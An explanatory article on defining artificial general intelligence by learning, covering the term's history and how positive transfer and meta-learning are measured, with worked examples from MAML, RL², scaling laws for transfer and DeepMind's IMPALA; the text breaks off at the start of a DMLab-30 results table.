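# Defining artificial general intelligence by transfer and learning to learn, and why definitions of AGI diverge

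## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and which definitions put learning first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is general rather than good at one kind of task. People who use the term agree on roughly that much, but disagree about what "general" requires. It could mean having a wide range of skills, scoring at human level on tests, or being able to do most paid work. In learning-based definitions, it means being able to pick up new skills.

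The opposite of AGI is narrow AI. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as examples of work that narrow systems do, each within its own domain. A chess program can beat every living player and still be unable to play draughts. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted, the writer Robin Sloan observes that famous systems such as AlphaGo (which played Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) were each trained for a particular purpose. Sloan thinks that language models broke this pattern, and that AGI is therefore already here.

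How general a system is and how capable it is are separate matters. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, by noting that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that on this reading AGI arrived with those language models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, doesn't call the same machines AGI, because they needed the internet's text to reach their current abilities. Bach says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn much better. The two disagree mainly about whether it matters how the machines gained their abilities, rather than about what those abilities are.

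The argument became public that month, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold.

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A task is a job with some way of telling good performance from bad, such as labelling a photograph or winning a game of Go. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure called the learning algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions, the result is a trained network, which holds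 the skill in its weights.

In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game, without being given the right answers. It receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The algorithm then changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A benchmark score shows what a system can do when tested. The score alone does not show whether the system needed ten examples or ten million to learn the tasks, or whether a programmer wrote the solution in. This missing information is a problem for someone who defines AGI by learning, but not for someone who defines it by skills.

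### Where the term came from

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is much older than the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the middle of the twentieth century, which seems to confuse the term with the ambition. In the 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, traced its history. The earliest use he could point to was from 1997, and he invited readers to send him an older one.

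Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a University of Maryland paper on arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that people limit the scale of industrial production and war because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless fights. In his view, machines that could replace people would remove that limit, and rival states would then feel pressure to build up first and perhaps to strike first.

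Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines advanced AGI as a machine that at least equals the human brain in "complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The machine need not be conscious or resemble a brain. The word "acquire" allows for learning, but Gubrud was concerned with machines replacing people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. A machine built with all the necessary knowledge would have worried him just as much.

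The term caught on through a book on approaches to powerful AI that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, with the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, Goertzel said he thought that title too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel felt that it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. He dates the book to 2005, and IBM dates it to 2007. He learned of Gubrud's use of the term only afterwards, and told MIRI that Gubrud had used it "in passing", though Gubrud's paper defines it.

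The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival phrase, "strong AI". Goertzel objected that it implied other systems were weak, which seemed a needlessly rude way to describe the chess champion Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Its drawback, which Goertzel conceded, was that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer to "is this AGI?" has to choose where to draw the line.

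People have since drawn it in different places. According to Science News, the term at first meant a computer that could do anything a person can, including fixing a car or making a cup of coffee. Robotics lagged behind computing, and many in the field cut the requirement down to whatever a person can do at a computer, and then to most of the "economically valuable" part of that. Three families of definition now compete with the learning-based one:

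- Performance definitions go by how many tasks a system can do and how well, whatever the route by which it got there.
- Definitions by human test scores go by whether a system matches people on tests of the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people.
- Economic definitions go by whether a system can do most of the work that people get paid for, which is close to what Gubrud had in mind.

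### Definitions that put learning first

Psychologists defined intelligence by learning long before there were machines to apply the idea to. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) brings together some seventy definitions. One of the shortest, quoted second-hand from a 2000 handbook, is by the psychologist H. Woodrow: "The capacity to acquire capacity." Suppose two pupils get the same exam mark, but one needed a week to prepare and the other needed a year. If both started from the same level, the first is more intelligent by Woodrow's definition, even though their marks are the same.

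Some contributors to the collection separate learning from its results less clearly. Colvin, a psychologist at Brown University, considered a person intelligent to the extent that he had learned, or could learn, to adjust to his environment. E. Boring goes furthest, defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Today's definitions by test score derive from his.

The AI researcher Roger Schank defined intelligence bluntly: "Intelligence means getting better over time." Pei Wang defined it more strictly, as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient knowledge means that the system faces situations its past hasn't fully prepared it for. Insufficient resources means that it has too little time and memory to work through every possibility. A program with a stored table of the best move in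 every position of noughts and crosses will never lose a game, but by Wang's definition it shows no intelligence, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs and never has to adapt. Woodrow's phrase doesn't specify whether the learner faces these shortages.

Peter Voss's is the only definition in the collection that uses the term AGI. Voss starts from "the ability to learn anything" and says that AGI requires a system that can acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills by itself. He adds a large further requirement, that the system be able to "improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". An animal that learned quickly, but no faster at the end of its life than at the beginning, would have plenty of Woodrow's capacity to acquire capacity, but it would fail Voss's second condition because its way of learning never improved.

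Legg and Hutter's own definition puts achieving goals ahead of learning. From the features that their seventy definitions share, they arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They say that learning and adapting are implicit in this, because an agent needs them to succeed widely. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), describes the definition as orientated to success and argues that knowledge, or the capacity for it, is not sufficient by itself. They have a point, since it would be odd to call a system intelligent if it could learn anything but never managed to use what it had learned.

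But learning is "implicit" only when the environments are open-ended, because builders then can't supply all the needed skills in advance and success depends on learning. In that case, the two kinds of definition pick out much the same systems. If the list of environments is fixed and the builders know it in advance, they can build in the skills, and the system can succeed at everything on the list without learning anything new. The definitions therefore disagree most on real tests, which tend to be finite lists of tasks that a system may have seen before.

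The name doesn't help in choosing between these definitions. Legg, who suggested it, defined intelligence by success across environments. Goertzel, who popularized it, defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Neither definition mentions learning, so it would be wrong to say that the term was originally about learning and that the industry later strayed from that meaning.

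*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) approaches the choice between definitions through the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar dispute over the word "probability". Carnap held that when a scientist replaces a loose everyday concept with a precise one, the replacement should be judged by whether it is satisfactory rather than whether it is correct. He had four criteria: similarity to the old usage, exactness, fruitfulness (whether it helps to state general laws) and simplicity. For example, zoologists narrowed "fish" to exclude whales, which made the concept less similar to the old usage but much more fruitful. Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. Something similar may well be true of "AGI".

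By these criteria, the usual weakness of learning-based definitions is that they are inexact. Chen complains that the phrase "learn well", in the Cambridge Dictionary's entry for intelligence, can mean different things for a person and a machine. Woodrow's and Schank's phrases have the same problem. One remedy is to score how efficiently a system gains new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. Another is to name an effect that learning should have and then look for it.

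### The wording of 2018

The second remedy appears in a 2018 article on the technology news site ExtremeTech, headlined "Artificial General Intelligence Is Here, and Impala Is Its Name". IMPALA was DeepMind's method for training a single agent on many tasks at once by reinforcement learning. The article defined AGI as one algorithm that can learn multiple tasks and shows positive transfer when it does so, a property "sometimes called meta-learning".

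This is more exact than "learn well", and an experimenter could test for it. It also conflates three properties that can occur separately. Multi-task learning is training one system on several tasks at the same time. Positive transfer is when learning one task improves performance on another or makes the other quicker to learn. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is when experience of many tasks improves a system's ability to learn new ones.

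A system can learn multiple tasks without any transfer between them. A single network trained on ten video games may play each one exactly as well as a separate network trained only on that game would. In that case, learning one game has not helped it with any other. It may even do worse than the separate networks if what it learns for one game interferes with the next, which is called negative transfer.

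Transfer can also happen without meta-learning. Someone who knows Spanish will find Italian easier because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar. This is strong positive transfer, but it gives no reason to expect that the same person will now learn chess, or even Japanese, faster, because what carried over was content. Meta-learning would be a change in how the person learns, such as finding out how to practise, and it should show up on new tasks that share little content with the old ones.

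Meta-learning also doesn't give an agent a stock of skills. An agent that has practiced on a thousand mazes might learn a new one in two attempts instead of fifty, but forget each maze as soon as it enters the next. It has learned how to learn mazes, but can solve only one at any given time.

The phrase "sometimes called meta-learning" has some basis, since a gain in learning ability that carries over to a new task is a sort of transfer. But transfer between two tasks doesn't always mean that a system has become a better learner. Evidence of transfer is also much easier to find, and under the 2018 wording it could be mistaken for evidence of improved learning ability.

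"One algorithm" is also ambiguous. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each, so nothing learned in chess carried over to Go. AlphaZero meets the first part of the definition if only the learning algorithm has to be general, but not if the trained system, with one set of weights, has to be. The second reading is fairer to the article, because positive transfer requires a single trained system, or at least something that passes from one task to the next.

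Even on the fairer reading, the definition can set a very low bar. It doesn't specify how many tasks a system must learn, how different they must be, or how well the system must perform, whether compared with people or by any other standard. Taken literally, it would count an agent as an artificial general intelligence if the agent learned two similar driving games, played both badly, and played the second slightly better because it had learned the first. The definition also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring improvement, which could be the same system without the first task, a specialist that spent all its training on the second, or a system that had an equal amount of practice in total. A single experiment can show positive transfer against one of these baselines and none against another.

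## What are positive transfer and meta-learning, and how are they measured?

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed in 1997 that an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta et al., 2023) illustrates this with a biologist who discovers a new species of insect, measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and has to guess the length of the next one. If her guess is better than it would have been before she saw the three, she has learned within a single task. Transfer and meta-learning concern how her experience with other species affects her guesses about this one.

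### Four properties, four tests

Continual learning is a fourth property, alongside multi-task learning, positive transfer and meta-learning. It means learning new things over time without forgetting old ones. Each of the four properties needs its own test.

| Property | A test that would show it |
|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Train one system on several tasks together, then score it on each of them |
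| Positive transfer | Train one copy on task X and then Y, train a second copy on Y alone, and compare them on Y |
| Meta-learning | Give the system held-out tasks (tasks kept out of its training) after it has met few others and again after it has met many, and count the trials each takes |
| Continual learning | Teach tasks one after another, then retest the early ones |

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that a system would pass the others. The survey *Meta-Learning* (2018) points out that multi-task learning doesn't in itself involve learning from earlier experience of other tasks, because the system learns all the tasks at the same time.

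A network can do well at multi-task learning and much worse at continual learning on the same data. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) made twenty tasks from images of handwritten digits, rotating the digits by a different angle for each task. When they shuffled all the images together, a small network reached 83% accuracy after one pass through the data. When they trained it on the tasks one after another, its final accuracy across all twenty was 53%. With five passes per task, that figure fell to 43%, while accuracy on the shuffled version rose to 89%. Training on the newest task had changed weights that the older tasks depended on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

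### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure of transfer from task X to task Y compares two learners after the same amount of practice on Y, one that had already practised X and one that started from scratch. Transfer is the first learner's score on Y minus the second's, so it is positive if practising X helped and negative if it hurt. Another measure compares how many trials each learner needs to reach a given score. The two measures can disagree, because practising X may raise scores on Y for the first hundred trials but lower them by the ten-thousandth.

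Lopez-Paz and Ranzato extended the idea to a sequence of T tasks. After the system finishes each task, they test it on all of them. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j just after it has finished learning task i, and let b(j) be the accuracy on task j of the same network before any training, when its weights are random. They then compute three averages:

- Average accuracy = the mean of R(T, i) over all T tasks. This is how well the system does on everything at the end.
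- Backward transfer = the mean of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over tasks 1 to T − 1. This is how much later learning has raised or lowered the score on each earlier task.
- Forward transfer = the mean of R(i − 1, i) − b(i) over tasks 2 to T. This is how much better than an untrained network the system does on each task before it has practised that task at all.

Suppose a system scores 90% on its first task right after learning it, and 60% at the end of the sequence. That task contributes −0.30 to backward transfer. If the system scores 25% on its second task before practicing it, where an untrained network scores 10%, that task contributes +0.15 to forward transfer.

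Forward transfer in this sense means doing better than random guessing on a task before training on it, which is different from learning the task faster. A system could start its second task at the level of random guessing, and so score zero, yet master the task in half the usual time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little forward transfer in their own experiments because their system received only a number identifying each task, so it couldn't work out what a new task required. They suggest testing more often, even after every example, to get a full learning curve for each task. For a definition of AGI based on learning, these curves are more useful evidence than the forward transfer score.

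### How much text is worth how much code?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They pre-trained networks on English text and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on a smaller set of programs in the language Python. For each network they recorded its error in predicting new Python code. They then worked out how much Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach that error from scratch. The extra Python that the second network needs is the "effective data transferred". When fine-tuning data is scarce, it follows a simple law:

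D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both measured in characters of Python. N is the number of weights in the network, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions. The exponents α and β set how fast transfer grows with fine-tuning data and with network size, and the constant k sets the overall scale. For transfer from text to Python, Hernandez and colleagues estimated k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

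For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, (D_F)^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774. Multiplying their product by 19,000 gives roughly 142 million characters, so by this formula pre-training on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the network saw. The paper's graph shows about 1,000 times for the same case, so the fitted law is off by a factor of about two here. That error is tolerable for a law fitted over more than four orders of magnitude in network size, but it is a reason not to quote the result to three figures.

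Because α is well below 1, the multiplier shrinks as real data accumulates. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the multiplier drops from 475 to about 72. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β didn't change. For the same 40-million-weight network, D_T is then about 550 million characters, nearly four times as much. They read a smaller α as a sign that two kinds of data are closer, but stress that this closeness depends on the direction of transfer, so English may help with Python more than Python helps with English.

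The English text came largely from the web, so it may already have contained some Python, which could explain the apparent transfer. Without fine-tuning, the larger networks did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers therefore added that much Python to the pre-training data. If hidden Python explained the whole effect, this should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the measured effect was real transfer from English.

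The law covers only the range where data is scarce, and the experiments used one target language and one type of network. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead models the error directly, with one term that shrinks as pre-training grows and another that stays the same however long pre-training lasts. The second term represents the part of a task that transfer can't supply, which Hernandez and colleagues' formula doesn't separate out. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses such measurements to divide training effort among types of scan according to how much training on one type improves results on the others. Error then fell faster with added computing than when effort was divided in proportion to each type's data (the average exponent was 0.425 against 0.325). The biggest gain was on PET scans of the head and neck, an "island" that benefited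 most from direct training.

### Is the tenth task easier than the second?

None of these measures shows that a system has become better at learning. In the 1990s Thrun, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied learners that face a stream of tasks, and found that methods that transferred knowledge across object-recognition tasks generalized more accurately from less data. The usual criterion for learning to learn comes from Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998). As *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) states it, the agent must improve in each new task faster, on average, than it did in past tasks.

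Consider two learners and four tasks, and suppose that each task would take 1,000 trials from scratch.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A, trials needed | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Learner A, saving | none | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Learner B, trials needed | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 200 |
| Learner B, saving | none | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Both learners show positive transfer on every task after the first. Learner A has reused something from its first task, perhaps how to operate the controls, without getting any better at learning. Learner B keeps getting better at learning. After two tasks, A would still rank ahead, because it saved 400 trials and B saved only 200. Even after three tasks, A has used fewer trials in total, 2,200 against 2,300. The difference that matters for a learning-based definition appears only over a longer series of tasks.

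If Thrun and Pratt's criterion is read as comparing each new task with the average past task, a learner could count as learning to learn forever because of one early gain. Learner A's third task took 600 trials, fewer than the average of 800 for its first two. Its fourth and hundredth tasks will also be quicker than the average past task, because that average will always include the slow first task. It seems better to ask whether the number of trials is still falling after the first few tasks. Vilalta and Drissi, who surveyed the field, suggest something similar when they describe meta-learning as a search for the best learning strategy as the number of tasks increases.

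A falling curve can also be misleading. Learner B's fourth task may have been easy, so an experimenter should measure a from-scratch learner on every task and vary the order of the tasks. B may also have accumulated content that helped with later tasks, as knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian, so the later tasks should share little content with the earlier ones.

Researchers have made this count in real experiments. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* records how many training examples a network needs to learn its i-th task while it keeps practicing all the earlier ones to maintain its performance. The toy example leaves out this continued practice, which matters because a learner that masters new tasks quickly but needs ever more time to revise old ones may not be gaining much.

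*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "quickly". Adaptation speed is how much a system improves per training step, while sample efficiency is how much it improves per example. A system that learns a task by going over the same five examples a thousand times has good sample efficiency but poor adaptation speed. The paper also describes meta-overfitting, where a system becomes very quick at learning the tasks it trained on but no quicker at learning others. We can detect this only by testing the system on held-out tasks.

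### MAML: learning a good place to start

Researchers can also directly train a system's ability to learn. Most methods have an inner loop, in which the learner learns one task, and an outer loop, which measures how well that learning went and adjusts the learner to improve the next round. Binz and colleagues use a definition that requires the adjusted learner to be "better than the original learner at learning from additional experience". The outer loop can adjust a single setting, such as the size of the learning steps, or the entire learning procedure.

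Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, adjust only the weights from which learning starts. Their method, MAML, works as follows:

1. Begin with a set of starting weights, θ, and draw a batch of tasks at random.
2. For each task i, copy θ and show the copy a handful of examples. Change its weights by one small step in the direction that reduces its error on them. This is the inner loop, and it produces adapted weights θ − η∇L_i(θ). Here L_i is the error on task i, ∇L_i(θ) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step.
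3. Test each adapted copy on fresh examples from its own task.
4. Change θ itself in the direction that reduces the total error from step 3, throw the copies away, and repeat with new tasks. This is the outer loop.

The objective is to choose θ so as to minimize

Σ_i L_i( θ − η∇L_i(θ) )

where the sum runs over the tasks, the inner L_i uses the first handful of examples, and the outer L_i uses the fresh ones. Ordinary pre-training on the same tasks minimizes Σ_i L_i(θ), the error before any adaptation. MAML doesn't care how badly θ performs as it stands, provided that one step from it leads somewhere good.

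Finn and colleagues show the difference with sine waves. Each task is to learn a wave of a particular height and horizontal shift from a few of its points. The same input has a different output on every wave, so a network pre-trained on all the waves together can at best learn a compromise that fits none of them. When Finn and colleagues fine-tuned this network on five points, it fitted those points but got the rest of the curve wrong. The MAML network recovered the wave from five points, even when they all came from one half of the input range, because it had learned from other waves that the curve repeats.

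On a harder test, a network had to sort pictures into five categories that were not in its training data, after seeing one example of each. MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for random guessing.

It is less clear that MAML makes a network better at learning, rather than just better prepared. Hoppmann and Scholz cite later research which found that the early layers of a MAML network hardly change when it learns a new task. Most of the benefit seems to come from features that already suit all the tasks, which is close to the transfer of content. MAML also makes what Hoppmann and Scholz call a rather strong assumption, that the best weights for the different tasks are close enough together to be reached from a single starting point in a few steps.

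### RL²: letting the memory do the learning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, went further and trained the learning procedure itself. They used a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, and updates it at every step, so that the state can act as a memory of what has happened so far. The method is as follows:

1. Draw a task at random, for example a new maze, and clear the network's memory.
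2. Let the network play several episodes of that task. At each step it receives what it observes, its own last action, the reward for that action, and a signal if the episode has ended. Its weights don't change.
3. When an episode ends, put the agent back at the start but leave its memory alone.
4. After the last episode, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total reward over all the episodes goes up. Then draw a new task.

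The method works because of the total in step 4. An agent can do well over several episodes in an unknown maze only if it learns where things are in the first and uses that knowledge in the second. The slow algorithm therefore favors weights that make the memory behave like a fast learning algorithm. Binz and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, such a network isn't a learning algorithm before this training, since more data doesn't improve its performance. Afterwards it can learn a new task with its weights frozen. A language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt also adapts without changing its weights, even if nobody designed it to do so.

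Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on slot machines with unknown odds, where a player must divide a limited number of pulls between testing machines and playing the best one found so far. With five machines and ten pulls, RL² won 6.7 times on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians derived for this problem, and 5 for random play. With fifty machines and 500 pulls, RL² won 439 times and the Gittins index won 464. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that strategy, so it was evidently capable of the better strategy but the outer loop had not found it.

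They then tested RL² on 1,000 mazes it hadn't trained on. The agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target on its first attempt and 39.1 on its second. Its weights were frozen, so the gain came from its memory. On the third to fifth attempts, the average rose to between 42 and 44 steps. The agent had trained on only two attempts per maze and hadn't learned to make use of more. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

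These are gains within one maze. Meta-learning is the slower change, over many training mazes, from a network that can't learn a maze to one that can. Hoppmann and Scholz conclude from later experiments that RL² is close to optimal on simple slot-machine problems but does poorly on simulated walking and running, where it improves a little at first and then hardly at all. When the required running speeds were outside the training range, RL² still scored around −150, while MAML scored no better than −400 (higher is better). DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent builds on the same idea.

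### When learning one thing makes another harder

One cause of negative transfer is that two tasks require opposite changes to the same weights, so a step that reduces the error on the new task increases it on the old one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method detects this by storing a few examples from each earlier task and checking whether the next step would increase the error on them. If so, the method replaces that step with the nearest one that wouldn't. On the rotated digits, it reached 86% accuracy after one pass, compared with 53% for the plain network.

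Two tasks may also require different outputs for the same input, as the sine waves do. A network can't get both right without some indication of which task it is doing, however large it is. Finn and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated robots that had to run in different directions or at different speeds. Pre-training these robots was in some cases worse than starting from random weights.

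A third cause is that pre-training can give a network a starting point that is hard to train away from. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than about 100 million characters of Python, their smallest networks did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained. The pre-trained versions never caught up, even with ten or a hundred times the data that a network of that size could make good use of. They called this "ossification". They hadn't tuned the training for this situation, and they say that better tuning might fix the problem or that larger networks might not have it.

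The insects illustrate a fourth cause, a false expectation. Binz and colleagues suppose that species' average lengths vary around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. A biologist who knows this and measures a single specimen at 16 centimetres should estimate the species' average at about 14, because the specimen is probably large for its species. For ordinary species, this knowledge will improve her estimates on average. But if she lands on an island of giant insects and her first specimen measures 40 centimetres, the same calculation gives about 31, while a novice with no expectations would say 40 and be much closer.

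### Why the same system can show different gains

Whether an experiment finds transfer, and how much, depends first on the baseline. Learner A saved 400 trials on its second task, but only after 1,000 trials on its first. If only the second task mattered, training on it directly would have taken fewer trials overall. The saving of 142 million characters of Python came from pre-training on 24 billion characters of text, about 170 times as much. Pre-training therefore didn't reduce total experience, but it was still worthwhile because English text is plentiful and one round of pre-training can serve any number of later tasks.

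Tuning matters nearly as much. In the rotated-digits experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method had backward transfer of +0.05 with one pass over each task and −0.02 with five, although the tasks, network and method were the same. Choosing settings that suit one of the two learners can also make the comparison unfair. Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for training from scratch on English, so their results may understate what fine-tuning could do.

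Transfer probably depends most on how similar the tasks are, and no one has an independent way to measure that similarity. Hernandez and colleagues infer how close two kinds of data are from the amount of transfer between them. This works well enough for planning, but it makes "similar tasks transfer well" close to true by definition. It also lets researchers get an impressive result easily by choosing tasks that are nearly the same, such as two driving games.

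### What theory guarantees

Learning to learn has to be relative to some family of tasks. Binz and colleagues cite a theorem by David Wolpert, which shows that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Whatever makes a learner faster on some tasks must make it slower on others, so a system can become better at learning only by coming to expect the kinds of task it will meet.

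Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out when this can succeed. A learner's inductive bias is the set of solutions it can consider. The set must be large enough to contain the right solution, but small enough that the learner can find it without a great many examples. Usually an expert chooses the set by hand. Baxter's learner instead draws several tasks from what he calls an environment and looks for a set that contains good solutions to all of them. He proved, under some restrictions on the sets available, that a set that does well on enough training tasks will also do well on new tasks from the same environment. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) presents the result as a bound on the number of tasks, and of examples per task, needed for this to hold with high probability.

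According to *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a system that learns n related tasks together may need as little as 1/n of the examples per task that it would need to learn one task alone. This best case applies when most of the difficulty is in learning what the tasks have in common. For instance, once a system has learned which features distinguish written characters in general, it needs only a few examples to learn each new character.

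The guarantee depends on the new tasks coming from the same environment as the old ones, and on tasks in that environment having something in common. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018) extends the theory to tasks that arrive one at a time, but still assumes a common structure. The environment is easy to specify for an agent that trains on random mazes, because a program generates them, but nobody can specify it for an artificial general intelligence, which is supposed to cope with tasks its builders didn't foresee. A good result on held-out mazes is evidence about other mazes from the same generator, but Baxter's theorem gives no assurance about any other tasks.

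## Have agents trained on many tasks met the learning-based definition?

IMPALA, the DeepMind agent that ExtremeTech called AGI in 2018, meets the article's definition if it is read literally. One network trained on 30 tasks did better on average than 30 networks trained on one task each, but the gain was only two percentage points in a like-for-like comparison. Nobody tested whether IMPALA had become better at learning. Later agents have shown much larger transfer. The Adaptive Agent, for example, learned new tasks about as quickly as people did, though only in the simulated world where it had trained.

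### How IMPALA works

In 2018, an agent could need a billion frames of play and several days to master a single task by reinforcement learning, so training on dozens of tasks at once was impractical. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, sped things up by dividing the work between many programs that play, called actors, and one that adjusts the weights, called the learner:

1. An actor copies the learner's current weights and plays its task for a fixed number of steps.
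2. The actor sends the learner a record of what it observed, which actions it took, how probable each action was, and what rewards it received.
3. The learner adjusts its weights using a batch of records from many actors, then goes straight on to the next batch.
4. The actor copies the new weights and carries on playing.

This system could process 250,000 frames a second, over 30 times as many as a single machine running A3C, a popular method at the time. To train one agent on many tasks, the researchers gave each task its own actors. The agent received no label identifying the task.

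The drawback is that the learner may change its weights several times before a record arrives, so the record shows what a slightly outdated agent did. A calculation called V-trace corrects for this. The network keeps an estimate, V(x), of the total reward it can expect from situation x onwards. When a record of n steps arrives that starts in situation x_s, V-trace computes a better target for that estimate:

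v_s = V(x_s) + Σ_t γ^(t−s) × (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) × ρ_t × [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)]

The sum runs over the n steps, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term in square brackets is how much better or worse step t turned out than the network predicted. The factors ρ_t and c_t correct for the delay. Both start from the probability that the learner's current network would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the actor's older copy would. In the experiments, Espeholt and colleagues capped both factors at 1.

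Suppose the older copy turned left with probability 0.5, but the current network would do so with probability 0.1. The ratio is 0.2, so whatever followed the left turn counts for a fifth as much. If the current network would turn left with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1.8 and the cap reduces it to 1. With no delay, every ratio is 1 and V-trace becomes the standard update.

The ExtremeTech article mistakenly credited V-trace with making IMPALA better at transfer between tasks. The V-trace formula contains nothing about tasks, and V-trace also helps agents that train on only one task and so have nothing to transfer. On a laser-tag game trained by itself, agents with V-trace reached an average score of 31.3, compared with 5.0 for agents with no correction. The single-task networks in DeepMind's comparison were also IMPALA agents with V-trace, so V-trace can't explain why the multi-task agent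 beat them. Espeholt and colleagues credit the multi-task training, as do Soyer, Purves and Espeholt (2018) in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training*.

### Two points of transfer on DMLab-30

The 30 tasks, a set called DMLab-30, all take place in 3D environments that the agent sees in first person, and all have the same controls. They include navigating mazes, following written instructions, foraging in natural-looking terrain and playing laser tag against scripted opponents.

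DeepMind reported human-normalised scores, calculated as (s − r)/(h − r), where s is the agent's score on a task, r is a random player's and h is a human reference player's. Random play therefore scores 0% and the human scores 100%. Espeholt and colleagues capped each task's score at 100% before averaging, so that superhuman play on one task couldn't make up for failure on another.

Thirty experts, each trained on a single task, averaged 44.5%, while one agent trained on all 30 tasks averaged 46.5%. The multi-task agent reached 49.4% with population-based training, which runs a group of agents side by side (24 in this case) and repeatedly adjusts settings such as the learning rate towards those of the best performers. The paper emphasises the 4.9-point gap between the experts and this last version, but that gap combines the effects of multi-task training and better tuning. Without the extra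 tuning, the gain is 2 points.

Even the 2-point gap is uncertain. The researchers chose settings that worked well across all 30 experts, and tuning each expert separately might have closed the gap. The scores are also the best that each type of agent achieved, with no indication of how much they would vary across repeated training runs.

The results for individual tasks are more interesting than the average. The tuned multi-task agent beat the experts on 19 tasks, lost on eight and tied on three. Here are five of them, as human-normalised scores worked out from the raw results:

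| Task | Single-task expert | Tuned multi-task agent |
|---|---|---|
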